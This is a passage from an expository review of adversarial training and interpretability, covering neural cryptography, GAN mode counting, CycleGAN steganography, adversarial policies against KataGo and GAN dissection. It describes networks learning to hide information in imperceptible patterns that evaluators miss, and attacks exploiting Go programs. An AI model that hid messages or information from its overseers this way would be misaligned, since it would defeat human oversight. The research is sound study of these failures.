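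The original Eve is a poor test of the encryption, since Alice had trained specifically to defeat it. Abadi and Andersen therefore froze Alice and Bob and retrained Eve from new random weights five times, for up to 250,000 steps each time. Of twenty 16-bit runs, six had already failed. In the other fourteen, the original Eve got more than 7.3 bits wrong, but the retrained Eves got between 4.67 and 6.97 wrong, with a mean of 6.1, so they recovered about 10 of the 16 bits on average, where guessing recovers 8. Abadi and Andersen counted a run as successful if Bob's error was at most 0.05 bits and Eve still got at least 6 wrong, a threshold they call somewhat arbitrary. Ten of the twenty runs succeeded. Results for 32 and 64 bits were similar, with success slightly more frequent at 64.

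Fresh opponents made a bigger difference in a harder version, in which Alice encrypts with a public key and only Bob has the private one. Alice and Bob often seemed to have learned to communicate secretly, until a retrained Eve read the messages nearly as well as Bob. In only one reported run did the messages stay secret from five fresh Eves. Even that result is limited, because an Eve's score is only a lower bound on how much information leaks, and a different attacker might recover more.

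Abadi and Andersen also tried to find out what cipher Alice had learned, though they did not attempt an exhaustive analysis. In one successful run, they flipped single bits of the key or message to see how the ciphertext changed. Flipping one key bit typically caused large changes in three to six of the ciphertext's 16 numbers and smaller changes in others. This rules out plain XOR, which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match, because flipping a key bit would then change only one bit of the ciphertext.

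Alice is a small network. For 16-bit messages, the reported layer sizes imply 1,024 weights in the first layer and 44 in the rest, excluding biases, so the whole network would fit on a few printed pages. Nevertheless, Meraouche (2023) judges in *Learning cryptography using adversarial neural networks* that deriving an exact encryption formula, though possible in theory, would take considerable time and effort. The training objective does little to narrow down the formula, because many ciphers satisfy it equally well. Even if Alice and Bob used only XOR, they could pair the 16 message bits with the 16 key bits in about 21 trillion ways. Meraouche also notes that networks trained separately on the same data need not arrive at the same cipher.

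Later work found the learned ciphers weak. Meraouche cites an analysis by Zhou and colleagues in which the ciphertexts failed standard tests of randomness and several statistical attacks succeeded against them. The successful attacks are more serious than the failed randomness tests, which would not matter much on their own. Abadi and Andersen never required the ciphertext to look random, and a ciphertext can carry an obvious label and still keep its message secret.

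In *Learning Perfectly Secure Cryptography to Protect Communications with Adversarial Neural Cryptography*, Coutinho and colleagues (2018) show how Eve can miss a leak entirely. They used a simpler network whose rounded weights a person can read as a list of XORs. The network could, in principle, learn the one-time pad, which XORs each message bit with its own random key bit and never reuses the key. The pad is unbreakable because each ciphertext bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the message.

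With no Eve, Alice and Bob communicated perfectly in all 30 runs but never learned a secure cipher. In one run the ciphertext was just the message with two pairs of bits swapped. With an Eve like the original one, they learned the one-time pad in 2 of 20 runs for 4-bit messages, 2 of 20 for 8 bits and none of 20 for 16 bits. One of the insecure ciphers used the same key bit for two different message bits. If those two ciphertext bits match, the two message bits must match as well, so the ciphertext reveals something about the message. But this doesn't improve Eve's score, because Eve must still guess which value the two bits share. Eve will get both right half the time and both wrong half the time, which averages one wrong bit out of two, the same as guessing at random.

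Coutinho and colleagues then gave Eve two messages and one ciphertext and had her decide which message the ciphertext came from. The leak helps with this task, because it lets Eve tell a message in which the two bits match from one in which they differ. The researchers also trained Eve far more than Alice and Bob. The networks learned the one-time pad in 19, 20 and 19 of 20 runs for the three message lengths. The experiments show that an eavesdropper can score at chance while information leaks, though not that the original, more complicated Alice had the same flaw. The researchers could be sure of the leak only because they had built a network they could read.

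### Counting a generator's pictures

A GAN's generator can also do well against its discriminator without matching the real data. The proof that its output matches the data assumed a discriminator of unlimited capacity. *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018), a survey, describes a theorem by Arora and colleagues that drops this assumption. Against a discriminator of size p, a generator can come within ε of the best possible objective while producing only on the order of p log p/ε² different images.

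Looking at samples one by one won't reveal this, since each may be a perfectly good picture. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, looked for repeats instead. Suppose a generator can make N different images, all equally likely. The second sample differs from the first with probability 1 − 1/N, the third differs from both with probability 1 − 2/N, and so on. The chance that s samples are all different is the product

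(1 − 1/N)(1 − 2/N) … (1 − (s − 1)/N)

For small x, 1 − x is close to e^(−x). The product is therefore about e raised to the power −(1 + 2 + … + (s − 1))/N. The sum in brackets is s(s − 1)/2, or roughly s²/2, so

probability of a repeat ≈ 1 − exp(−s²/2N)

This is the birthday paradox, in which 23 people are enough for a better than even chance that two share a birthday. With s = 400 samples from N = 160,000 possible images, s²/2N is 0.5 and the chance of a repeat is about 39 per cent. For an even chance, N would have to be about 115,000. Arora and Zhang use a simpler rule that if s samples often contain a repeat, the generator makes about s² different images.

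A generator's output varies continuously, so two samples will almost never agree in every pixel. Arora and Zhang had a program pick the 20 most similar pairs in each batch, then checked by eye whether any showed the same picture. For faces, the program compared pixels. For small photographs of animals and vehicles, where pixel comparison didn't work, it compared activations in a separate classifier. Because a person makes the final decision, the only mistake a crude comparison can cause is a missed duplicate. A better comparison could therefore only lower the estimate of how many distinct pictures the generator can produce. The estimate also depends on how alike two pictures must be before a person calls them the same, and a stricter judge would get a larger number.

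Two GANs trained on about 200,000 celebrity photographs produced a duplicate at least half the time in batches of about 400 images, which suggests they could generate at most 160,000 different faces. Batches of 640 contained a duplicate 90 per cent of the time, and the formula then gives about 89,000. Both estimates are smaller than the training set. ALI, a design that trains an encoder along with the generator, needed batches of 1,000, which suggests up to a million faces. But the survey of GANs describes a similar theorem for ALI, so its objective doesn't guarantee variety either.

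For a GAN trained on ten classes of small photographs, the batch size needed for an even chance of a duplicate ranged from 50 for cars and frogs to 500 for aeroplanes, birds, deer and ships. By the s² rule, the GAN could produce about 2,500 different cars and 250,000 different aeroplanes. The data set has 6,000 pictures of each. Arora and Zhang found that the training image closest to a duplicated picture was quite different from it, so the generator was not simply copying.

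The test's weak point is its assumption that all images are equally likely. Suppose one image comes up 10 per cent of the time and the other samples are spread over an enormous number of images. Twenty samples will then contain a repeat more often than not, despite the huge variety. Something like this happened with a GAN trained on bedrooms, where 43 of 900 samples contained the same noise pattern. Once Arora and Zhang ignored those, the closest remaining pairs did not look alike, and they call the bedroom results inconclusive. Borji (2018), in *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures*, points out that the birthday theorem assumes uniform sampling, while Arora and Zhang claim that their test works even for very uneven distributions. Their own example of the 10 per cent image suggests that repeats measure only an effective number, meaning how many equally likely images would repeat as often.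 The full range of images may be much wider. Such unevenness would still be a fault in the generator, as Arora and Zhang say.

The test also gives some evidence about the cause. Arora and Zhang trained GANs with discriminators of eight sizes, keeping the other settings the same, and found that the estimated number of faces grew almost in proportion to the discriminator's size before levelling off. This fits the theorem, though they describe the experiment as a crude first test. Counting repeats cannot show which pictures are missing, so researchers have also segmented generated and real scenes and compared the objects in them.

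### Details hidden in a map

In the next case the output looked right and was not what it seemed. CycleGAN is a method for translating images of one kind into another without matched pairs to learn from. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network, F, turns a photograph x into a map, and another, G, turns a map y into a photograph. Two discriminators compare the results with real maps and real photographs. A further term, the cycle loss, penalises any difference between an image and what comes back after a round trip:

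|G(F(x)) − x| + |F(G(y)) − y|

Developers of such a system hope the map will show what is in the photograph, with roads where the roads are. An ordinary map leaves out the colour of a roof and the position of most trees, so many photographs fit the same map and the original can't be recovered exactly from it. The cycle loss still penalises the system when the photograph it rebuilds from the map differs from the original.

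Chu and colleagues noticed the problem in a photograph of a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The generated map showed the roof as plain grey, but the photograph G produced from that map had every dot in place. The same thing happened with nearly every photograph they tried. When they increased the local contrast of the map, fine variations appeared in areas that had looked blank.

A person can't see such variations, but they can hold a lot of information. If each pixel in a grey patch of 100 by 100 can be one brightness level lighter, one level darker or unchanged, the patch can take 3^10,000 forms that all look grey. The discriminator had to reject maps that looked unreal, but a signal this faint apparently added little to F's loss. The two losses together rewarded a map that looked ordinary and encoded the photograph in its texture.

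Chu and colleagues disturbed the faint variations to confirm that G depended on them. Random noise of about three brightness levels out of 256 changed G's photograph almost as much as any amount of noise could. Noise that varied smoothly from pixel to pixel hardly changed the photograph, although it altered the broad shapes that a person would call the map. Saving the map as a JPEG file, which discards fine detail, destroyed the reconstruction. These results are strong evidence that most of the information was in fine, faint patterns. Experiments with so-called non-robust features show that image classifiers can use such patterns too.

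The researchers learned less about the code itself. In one experiment they edited a tree into a grassy field, first in one place and then in another, and recorded how the map changed each time. When they added both changes to the original map, G drew both trees, so in this case the signals added up. But each change spread far beyond the tree, and G could still draw the tree when they removed the distant part. Adding the same change to the map of a different scene did not always produce a tree, and sometimes produced odd marks. The researchers therefore found no simple code in which one pattern always stands for a tree.

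This fault can be repaired without knowing the full code. *Focus on Content not Noise* (2023) deals with it in a CycleGAN that makes artificial microscope images of cell nuclei, which are used to train another network to outline nuclei. The repair relied only on knowing where in the image the hidden signal was. Adding a filter that removes fine detail from the generated images suppressed the signal, and the outlining network did better.

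### Go programs and weak opponents

Go is in some ways a fairer test of robustness than images, because the program must choose from a short list of legal moves and its opponent can only play moves. Players take turns placing stones, and a group of stones with no empty point beside it comes off the board. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned mainly by self-play. It combines a neural network with a search, whose size is measured in "visits" per move, and plays above human level with about 64 visits or more.

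*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an opponent trained specifically to beat KataGo. It won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The opponent loses to amateurs but beats KataGo because KataGo misjudges ring-shaped groups of its own stones and lets them die, a clearer description of a failure than most tests of behaviour give. The same opponent beat other strong Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to beat such programs the same way, unaided.

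*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already introduced the first, which started a small share of self-play games, initially 0.08 per cent, from positions based on the ring attack. For the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which a new opponent searched for weaknesses and KataGo then trained against it. For the third, they trained a Go program built on a vision transformer instead of the convolutional networks used in KataGo and its rivals. This program won two of three games against professionals.

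Each of the two training defences worked against the attacks it had met. The network from the nine rounds beat all eight earlier opponents, and KataGo stopped losing to the original one. Tseng and colleagues then trained new opponents:

| Network | Visits per move | New opponent's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
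| KataGo after nine rounds | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The first of these opponents exploited a new weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit and then cannot recapture because a rule forbids repeating positions. The others all used some form of the ring. Human players find these variations minor and equally easy to answer.

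The defences did help. The opponent that won 81 per cent of games against the nine-round network won only 4 per cent when that network searched 4,096 visits per move. But this opponent had needed less than 5 per cent of the computing power used for the network it beat. Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them, so Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work.

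These figures show that past games support only a narrow guarantee. If a program loses none of 300 games to an opponent, it probably loses to that opponent less than 1 per cent of the time, because a program with a 1 per cent loss rate would have about a 95 per cent chance of losing at least once in 300 games. The calculation assumes that future games resemble past ones, which is not the case when an opponent is trained to find a weakness. A new opponent's win rate is more durable evidence, since it proves that the program is at least that easy to exploit.

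The cause of the weakness is still uncertain. KataGo's developer suggested that convolutional networks learn a local rule for judging whether a group is alive, and that this rule fails on large groups. The transformer is evidence against blaming convolution, because it lost 2.5 per cent of its games to Wang's original opponent, which amateurs can beat, before any opponent had trained against it. Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play, in which a program meets only opponents that share its weaknesses, but they don't rule out a more general fault of deep learning or the possibility that a different design could fix the problem.

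They also write that the programs fail to represent ring shapes as a feature, but lost games alone can't establish that. The network might not represent the ring at all, or it might represent the ring but not use it when evaluating whether the group will live. The two stones given away are a reason for caution, because KataGo's network receives the moves forbidden by the repetition rule as input and still blundered. To tell a missing feature from an unused one, researchers need to examine the activations and change them.

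## Interventions inside image generators

Image generators are well suited to experiments that change activations, because the result of each change is a picture that anyone can inspect.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) studied Progressive GANs, which learn to make small pictures before large ones, in *GAN Dissection*. The networks had learned from photographs of scenes such as kitchens, bedrooms and church exteriors, without labels for the objects in them. Each layer must contain information about every visible object, since the later layers make the picture from that layer's activations alone. The researchers wanted to know whether the information about trees, for example, is in a few identifiable units or spread over the whole layer.

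### Matching units to objects

The generators are convolutional, which means that each unit in a layer applies the same weights at every position of a grid. A unit therefore produces a grid of activations, its activation map, where an ordinary neuron produces one number. In the layer that Bau and colleagues used for most of their experiments, 512 units each produce an 8×8 map, and the finished picture has 256×256 pixels. The procedure for comparing a unit with an object class such as trees is:

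1. Generate a picture, record the unit's activation map and enlarge it to the size of the picture.
2. Mark the pixels where the activation exceeds a threshold.
3. Run a separate segmentation network, which names the object that each pixel belongs to, and mark the pixels it labels "tree".
4. Divide the number of pixels that have both marks by the number that have at least one.

Suppose the unit is active on 100 pixels, trees cover 80, and 60 pixels are in both groups. Then 100 + 80 − 60 = 120 pixels are in at least one group, and the score, called the intersection over union, is 60/120 = 0.5. The researchers summed both counts over a sample of 1,000 pictures before dividing. For each unit and class, they chose the activation threshold that made whether the unit was active at a pixel most informative about whether the pixel belonged to the class.

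A unit counted as matching a class if it scored above 0.05 and also got more than 75 per cent of pixels right. The 0.05 threshold is low. If a unit is active on 100 pixels and trees cover 110, an overlap of only 10 pixels is enough to reach it. But a high score is hard to get, because each cell of an 8×8 map covers a block of 32×32 pixels, so even a unit that responded perfectly to trees could not trace their outline.

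One unit in a dining-room generator scored 0.34 for tables, and the tables it matched differed in colour, material, shape and viewpoint. In the same layer, 31 of the 512 units matched tables or parts of tables, and a living-room generator had 65 units that matched sofas. The first layer had almost no units that matched an object. Most object matches were in layers 4 to 7 of 14, and from layer 10 on the units matched materials, edges and colours.

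The discriminator seems to affect which features form in the generator. When the discriminator received statistics on how much the pictures in each batch varied, the number of object, part and material types with a matching generator unit rose by more than 40 per cent. The comparison covers only one trained network of each kind, so some of the difference could be chance.

Bau and colleagues also showed people the pictures that most strongly activated each of the 512 units in one layer of a living-room generator, and asked them to describe the pictures in a word or two. For 201 units, at least half of the answers agreed. The other 311, most of the layer, had no simple label that people agreed on. The segmentation network confidently labelled 154 of the 201, and raters accepted 149 of those labels. It had no confident label for the remaining 47, including one that responded to white bars at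 the top and bottom of the picture, for which the network has no category.

People's labels can also be unreliable because people see only a few pictures. One unit seemed to represent sofas in the 20 pictures where it was most active, but across 1,000 pictures it matched ceilings more often than sofas.

A unit's label can also be correct but incomplete. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, used the peak activation of a "window" unit in a kitchen generator to predict whether a picture would contain a large window. The prediction was right 78.2 per cent of the time, compared with about half for guessing. Some pictures had large windows even though the unit's activation was low, so other units must also be able to draw them. The segmentation network is also far from perfect, with an average score against human labels of only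 23.4 per cent for objects.

### Switching units off and on

Overlap with trees doesn't prove that a unit draws trees, because later layers might ignore it. Bau and colleagues therefore intervened on groups of units. Ablation sets the units to zero. Insertion sets each one to a fixed high value, its average activation at places where the object is present. The average causal effect on trees is then

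E[trees after insertion] − E[trees after ablation]

where E is an average over pictures and places. If trees cover 30 per cent of the tested area after insertion and 6 per cent after ablation, the effect is 0.24. To make rare and common objects comparable, the researchers divided by the area that the object normally covers. If trees normally cover 12 per cent, the result is 2.

There are about 4 × 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 units out of 512, too many to test. Bau and colleagues instead gave each unit a setting between 0, which leaves it alone, and 1, which changes it fully. They used gradient descent to search for settings with a large causal effect, starting from the overlap scores and penalizing high settings. They then kept the 20 units with the highest settings, which aren't guaranteed to be the best 20.

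The inputs that a search identifies as controlling a feature depend partly on the search method. Li, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs via Correlation Analysis*, looked for the inputs that control each type of clothing in a small GAN with 100 random input numbers. One search moved the numbers one at a time and recorded the change in a classifier's score, and the other adjusted all of them together. The two sets of inputs overlapped by 75 per cent on average, with complete overlap for sandals but only 40 per cent for coats.

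In conference rooms, ablating 20 units removed most of the people, curtains or windows, depending on which units the researchers chose, but tables and chairs only got smaller or sparser. Windows were also much harder to remove from bedrooms than from conference rooms. Bau and colleagues suggest that objects are harder to remove when the generator has learned that the scene needs them, as a conference room more or less needs chairs. The experiment can't distinguish this from another plausible explanation, which is that tables and chairs depend on more units, so removing 20 leaves more of them working.

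In some scenes a painting appeared where the window had been. A program that counts window pixels records this as a removal, though a framed rectangle remains on the wall. Both the choice of units and the measurement of the result relied on the same segmentation network, so a confusion between windows and paintings would affect both.

In the 2020 experiments, Bau and colleagues removed the 20 units that best matched trees from a generator of church scenes. Over 10,000 pictures, the area of trees fell by 53.3 per cent. The buildings stayed, and walls and windows appeared where the trees had been. The researchers infer that the generator had computed details of the building that the tree then hid. But the later layers might have filled the gap only once the tree was gone, using the building on either side. Looking for signs of the hidden windows in the activations before the units are removed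 would help to decide between these explanations.

Nearly half of the tree area survived, so the 20 units were not the only ones that draw trees. For an image classifier, the same researchers tested both removing the important units and keeping only those units. Removing the 20 most important units of the last convolutional layer cut its accuracy at recognising ski resorts from 81.4 to 53.5 per cent, where chance is 50. Keeping only those 20 and removing the other 492 left it at 77.7 per cent. This is much better evidence that those units are responsible for recognising ski resorts. Inserting tree units into a generator is a weaker test of the same kind, because the other 492 units keep running.

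To insert doors into generated images of churches, Bau and colleagues set 20 door units in the generator to their high values at a single position in the feature map. A door often appeared if the position was on a building, and its size, material and orientation suited the wall. This worked best where there was already a window or bricks. No door appeared in the sky or on a tree. The change in the network's activity grew from layer to layer, peaked at layer 12, and grew more at positions where a door became visible.

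This shows that the units' effect depends on what surrounds them, so they don't simply mean "draw a door here". The later layers may never have received strong door activations in the middle of a sky during training. Their response could therefore be an accident of how they handle unfamiliar activations, rather than a learned rule against doors in the sky. Bau and colleagues say that they can't yet explain how the later layers suppress the signal.

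The method is useful in practice whether or not this is settled. By looking at the pictures that activated each unit most strongly, a person could find 20 units associated with visible flaws in about ten minutes. Bau and colleagues set these units to zero and measured the Fréchet inception distance, which compares generated and real pictures by the activations they cause in another network (lower is better). The distance fell from 43.16 to 27.14, while zeroing 20 random units left it at 43.17. People preferred the repaired picture to the original 72.4 per cent of the time, compared with 49.9 per cent when random units were zeroed.

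The random comparison makes this good evidence that the chosen units cause the flaws. The researchers measured the distance on pictures in which those units were especially active, which partly explains the large improvement. An average picture would improve less.

### Objects the generator leaves out

In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) looked for objects that a generator leaves out, which neither studying its units nor the birthday test can reveal. They ran a segmentation network on 10,000 generated and 10,000 real pictures and compared the area each of 336 object classes covered in the two sets. A generator of church images produced too few people, cars and fences.

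The Fréchet segmentation distance sums up the differences between generated and real images in one number. For a single class, it is the squared difference between the average areas plus the squared difference between the standard deviations of those areas. With many classes, it also accounts for which objects occur together. Among bedroom generators, an older design called WGAN-GP scored 428.4, a Progressive GAN 85.2 and StyleGAN, a later design, 22.6. Two random samples of real bedrooms differed by 5.57, so StyleGAN's distance from the data was still about four times what chance alone would produce.

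Area statistics don't show whether the generator leaves people out or draws them so badly that the segmentation network doesn't detect them. To find out, the researchers looked for the closest match the generator could make to photographs that contain people. Searching over the random inputs failed because the network has too many layers, so they split the generator into early and late layers and searched for activations at the split. The late layers can make any picture the whole generator can, given the activations the early layers would supply. So if the late layers can't reproduce a photograph from any activations, the whole generator can't either.

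Large human figures and the parallel lines of fences were missing from the reconstructions, and the scene continued where the people had been. When the bedroom generator had to reproduce a dining table with a white cloth, the result looked like a bed with a white sheet.

The argument holds only if the search finds the right activations whenever they exist. Bau and colleagues report over 99 per cent accuracy, but they measured this on the generator's own pictures. Real photographs may be harder, and the search also penalised activations far from its first guess. A person missing from one reconstruction is therefore not conclusive evidence, but it is more convincing because the area statistics, which involve no search, also show too few people.

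The formula for the best discriminator, D = a/(a + b), suggests one reason why a generator might leave things out. Suppose half of the real photographs show people, and the generator draws none but is otherwise perfect. A picture without people is then twice as common in its output as in the data, so the best discriminator scores it 1/3, compared with 1/2 if the generator were perfect. A picture with a badly drawn person never occurs in the data, so it scores close to 0. Leaving people out therefore lowers the generator's score much less than drawing them badly. This can't be the only reason, because Bau and colleagues could not explain why the church generator neglected people more than fountains, which are rarer in the photographs.

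### Directions in latent space

A generator's random input numbers form a latent space, as do the lists of numbers it computes from them early on. Each picture corresponds to a point in the space, and moving the point changes the picture. The theorem on independent factors implies that nothing in the GAN objective favours one number for each attribute. Researchers therefore look for a direction for each attribute, and moving along it can change all the numbers at once.

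In *GANSpace*, Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020) used principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which a cloud of points is most spread out, then the most spread-out direction at right angles to it, and so on. In StyleGAN, a small network first turns the random inputs into 512 intermediate numbers, which then influence every later layer. Härkönen and colleagues computed these numbers for many random inputs, found their principal components and shifted a picture's numbers along each one. A person then looked at how the picture changed and named the changes.

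The first 20 or so components contained all the large changes in viewpoint and layout. When the researchers fixed the first eight for a picture of a cat and randomised the other 504, the cat's appearance and the background changed, but the pose and camera angle hardly did. Fixing eight random directions had no such effect, so the components reflect some structure in the network.

But many of these edits change several things at once. In a face generator, the second component turns the head and also changes the apparent gender. Applying it only to the first three layers turns the head with less change to other features. Making a car look "sportier" also puts it on an open road, while a "family" car comes with woods or city streets, perhaps because advertisements show them that way. Some edits also work on only some pictures. For example, adding wrinkles ages an adult's face but has no significant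 effect on a child's. *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization* (Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan, 2023) found that independent component analysis, a related method, separates the attributes better.

Researchers can also start from an attribute and look for its direction. Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, did this with a method called InterFaceGAN. They generated 500,000 faces and had a classifier score each one for age, gender, smile, pose and glasses. For each attribute, they took the 10,000 highest and 10,000 lowest scorers and fitted a flat boundary between the two groups in the space of random inputs. Moving an input at right angles to this boundary edits the attribute in the generated face.

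Such a boundary is a linear probe, a simple classifier fitted to a network's internal numbers to see whether it can predict some property from them. The probes were right for 95.6 to 100 per cent of new faces with clear attributes, which came from the top and bottom 2 per cent of scores. Accuracy over all the generated faces is a better guide to ordinary faces, and it ranged from 75.3 per cent for age to 90.3 per cent for pose. An accurate probe shows only that someone can read the property from the numbers. Shen and colleagues also moved along the direction and saw the face change, which showed that the generator responds to it.

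Their ageing edit shows how moving a face along one direction can change several attributes. Let n₁ be the age direction and n₂ the gender direction, each of length 1, with older and male as positive. The overlap between n₁ and n₂, which is the sum of the products of their entries, was 0.49. Each random input follows the standard bell curve, and so does a face's position along any direction. Moving an average face 2 units along n₁ makes it older than about 98 per cent of faces. It also moves the face 2 × 0.49 = 0.98 units along n₂, which makes it more male than about 84 per cent of faces. In the pictures, people tended to turn into men as they aged.

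The remedy is to subtract the part of n₁ that lies along n₂ and move along n₁ − 0.49n₂. Moving by twice this vector leaves the gender position unchanged and shifts the age position by 2 × (1 − 0.49²), or about 1.52. Shen and colleagues found that this method works and used it to add glasses without changing age or gender.

The overlap between the age and gender directions may come from the training photographs, in which older people were more often men, rather than from a defect in training. When a generator's inputs are independent and normally distributed, the correlation between positions along two directions equals the overlap between those directions. If age and gender both depend linearly on the inputs, a generator that reproduces the correlation between them must therefore have overlapping directions for the two. Across the generated faces, the classifier's scores for age and gender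 had a correlation of 0.42, close to the overlap of 0.49.

StyleGAN's intermediate numbers don't have to follow a bell curve, and editing them usually gives cleaner results, but subtracting the overlap between two directions can still fail to separate their effects. Shen and colleagues found an age direction that also added glasses, although it was almost at right angles to the glasses direction. Subtracting the overlap removed almost nothing, so the glasses stayed. Directions at right angles in latent space can therefore change the same thing in the picture.

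The size of an edit also matters, because large edits reveal little about how the network normally works. They produce pictures it would almost never generate without the edit. Fewer than one random input in a million lies more than 5 units from the boundary, and when Shen and colleagues pushed faces further than that, the faces no longer looked like the same person. *High Resolution Face Editing with Masked GAN Latent Code Optimization* (2021) reports a similar problem with the method in StyleGAN2, a revised StyleGAN, where large steps usually change the person's identity along with the attribute.

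### Single style channels

The intermediate numbers in StyleGAN2 don't act on the picture directly. Each layer converts them into style channels, numbers that each set the strength of one activation map. A generator of 1024×1024 faces has 6,048 of these, and another 3,040 that affect only colour. Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, compared the channels with the earlier spaces on 31 attributes of generated faces:

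| Space | One attribute per number | One number per attribute | Attributes predictable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random inputs | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| Intermediate numbers | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| Style channels | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

Each score has a maximum of 1. The intermediate numbers predict the attributes nearly as well as the style channels do, so the difference lies in how the information is arranged. Wu and colleagues say this is because each intermediate number affects a whole layer, while a style channel affects only one map. This fits the earlier point that a network cannot mix its hidden neurons as freely as its inputs.

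For 16 of 26 attributes, at least one style channel controlled only that attribute. Wu and colleagues compared methods using edits that raised a classifier's score for grey hair by the same amount. The InterFaceGAN direction also added wrinkles, and the GANSpace direction aged the rest of the face. The single style channel appeared to change only the hair. Results from classifiers for other attributes were consistent with this, though they can detect changes only in the attributes they cover.

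No single channel controlled the other ten attributes, which included "young", "chubby" and "high cheekbones". Each of these names may cover several changes that aren't controlled from one place in the network. Most channels are also harder to describe than the best examples suggest. Only 1,871 of the 6,048 channels for faces consistently affected one region of the image, as did only 421 of the 5,376 for bedrooms. Even among the 20 channels most specific to the eyes, the researchers found a meaningful effect for only six.

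Wu and colleagues also had problems with unfamiliar activations. To edit a real photograph, they first had to find settings that reproduce it. Searching over the style channels gave the closest match, but later edits produced unnatural flaws. Edits looked more natural when they searched over the intermediate numbers, although the match was poorer. With thousands of channels to adjust, the search could match the photograph using combinations that the generator never produces on its own, and a channel's effect in ordinary pictures then poorly predicted its effect in the photograph.

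### What discriminators respond to

Bau and colleagues did not analyze the discriminator because it only has to learn the difference between real and generated images, while the generator must represent everything needed to make an image. Starting with the generator is reasonable, but the discriminator is its only source of information about real images, so the discriminator's features also matter for explaining what the generator learns.

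Discriminators can learn to recognize objects as well as flaws. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* describes a discriminator for bedroom pictures, part of an early convolutional design called DCGAN, whose features respond to beds and windows. DCGAN's designers also used a discriminator's features to classify small photographs, with good results. In *Is Discriminator a Good Feature Extractor?*, Mao, Tan and colleagues (2019) offer a theory of why this is possible. They argue that in successful training, the best discriminator gives every real image the same score, but the features behind the score can still differ. For example, if the last layer adds two features, a bed with values (3, 1) and a window with values (1, 3) both score 4, but the features still distinguish them.

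The proof assumes that both networks are optimal at every step, which real training doesn't achieve. It also shows only that training permits such features, not that they will form or that a person could name them. In a GAN for images of limestone, *Stochastic reconstruction of an oolitic limestone by generative adversarial networks* (2017) found filters for pores and edges in the discriminator's first layer, but after the second layer the pores were no longer recognisable.

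This is evidence about what the units respond to, like the matching step in *GAN Dissection*. The causal step would be to switch off the bed features and check whether the discriminator gets worse at telling real bedrooms from generated ones.

### Newer generators

These methods are still in use, but mostly on older networks. De Mitri and colleagues' 2025 survey presents dissection, GANSpace and the study of omitted objects as ways to understand GANs. *LatentGandr* (2026), which describes a tool for exploring latent spaces, discusses GANSpace mainly in connection with StyleGAN. According to the paper, directions in GANs correspond to nameable attributes better than those in diffusion models do.

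Much of the research has moved to other kinds of generator. *Unfolding Generative Flows with Koopman Operators* (2025) describes how the rise of diffusion models and the similar flow models led researchers to ask whether techniques developed for GANs would carry over. *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* (2026) needed a generator with separate, nameable controls. Earlier experiments of this kind used StyleGAN with GANSpace, but many of the GANSpace directions changed several attributes at once. The 2026 paper uses SliderSpace, which can control the more realistic FLUX models. SliderSpace relies on small trained additions to a model's weights, so a slider that changes only one attribute is weaker evidence about what the original network does than a direction already present in it.

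FLUX Schnell is a product of adversarial compression, but sliders for the FLUX family don't isolate what the discriminator contributed. The unit-by-unit results above come from Progressive GANs and StyleGAN2, which were trained against a discriminator from the start. Many current one-step generators began as diffusion models and were trained against a discriminator only late in the process, so most of their features may come from their diffusion training. To find out what the adversarial stage changed, researchers would have to dissect the same generator before and after it.

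## Robust and standard networks compared: what they respond to

The effects of adversarial training are fairly easy to study in image classifiers. Researchers train two networks of the same design on the same photographs, but use adversarial training for only one. If the two networks then respond to different things, the training is the likely cause. The main alternative explanation is chance, because networks with different random starting weights also differ somewhat. A result is therefore more convincing when it holds for several pairs.

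### Two ways of looking

To compute an input gradient, a program runs an image through the network and then works backwards from the output to the pixels, keeping every weight fixed. This gives one slope for each pixel value, or 3,072 for a 32×32 colour picture. Each slope describes only how a tiny change in that value affects the output. Drawn as a picture, the slopes form a saliency map, in which the pixels that most affect the output stand out.

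Feature visualisation starts from a photograph or random noise, calculates how each pixel affects a chosen neuron or class score, moves every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the score, and repeats. The attack used in robust training works the same way, but with a much tighter limit on how far the pixels can change. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) set the limit for visualisation at about 15 times its training value for small photographs and 40 times for larger ones.

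Searching for an image that raises a standard network's class score usually produces something that looks like the original image covered in noise (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2019, *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*). Researchers have therefore added penalties that steer the search towards natural-looking images. Suppose a speckled image gets a class score of 5 and a roughness penalty of 4, while a smooth image gets a score of 3 and a penalty of 0.5. Subtracting the penalties leaves 1 and 2.5, so the search returns the smooth image, although the network responds more strongly to the speckled one. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, object that such penalties hide patterns the network uses.

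### One strong cue and a hundred weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues use a simple model to show why robust and standard training can favour different features. A classifier has to predict a label that is equally likely to be +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label 95 per cent of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. A hundred weak features each equal 0.3 times the label plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1.

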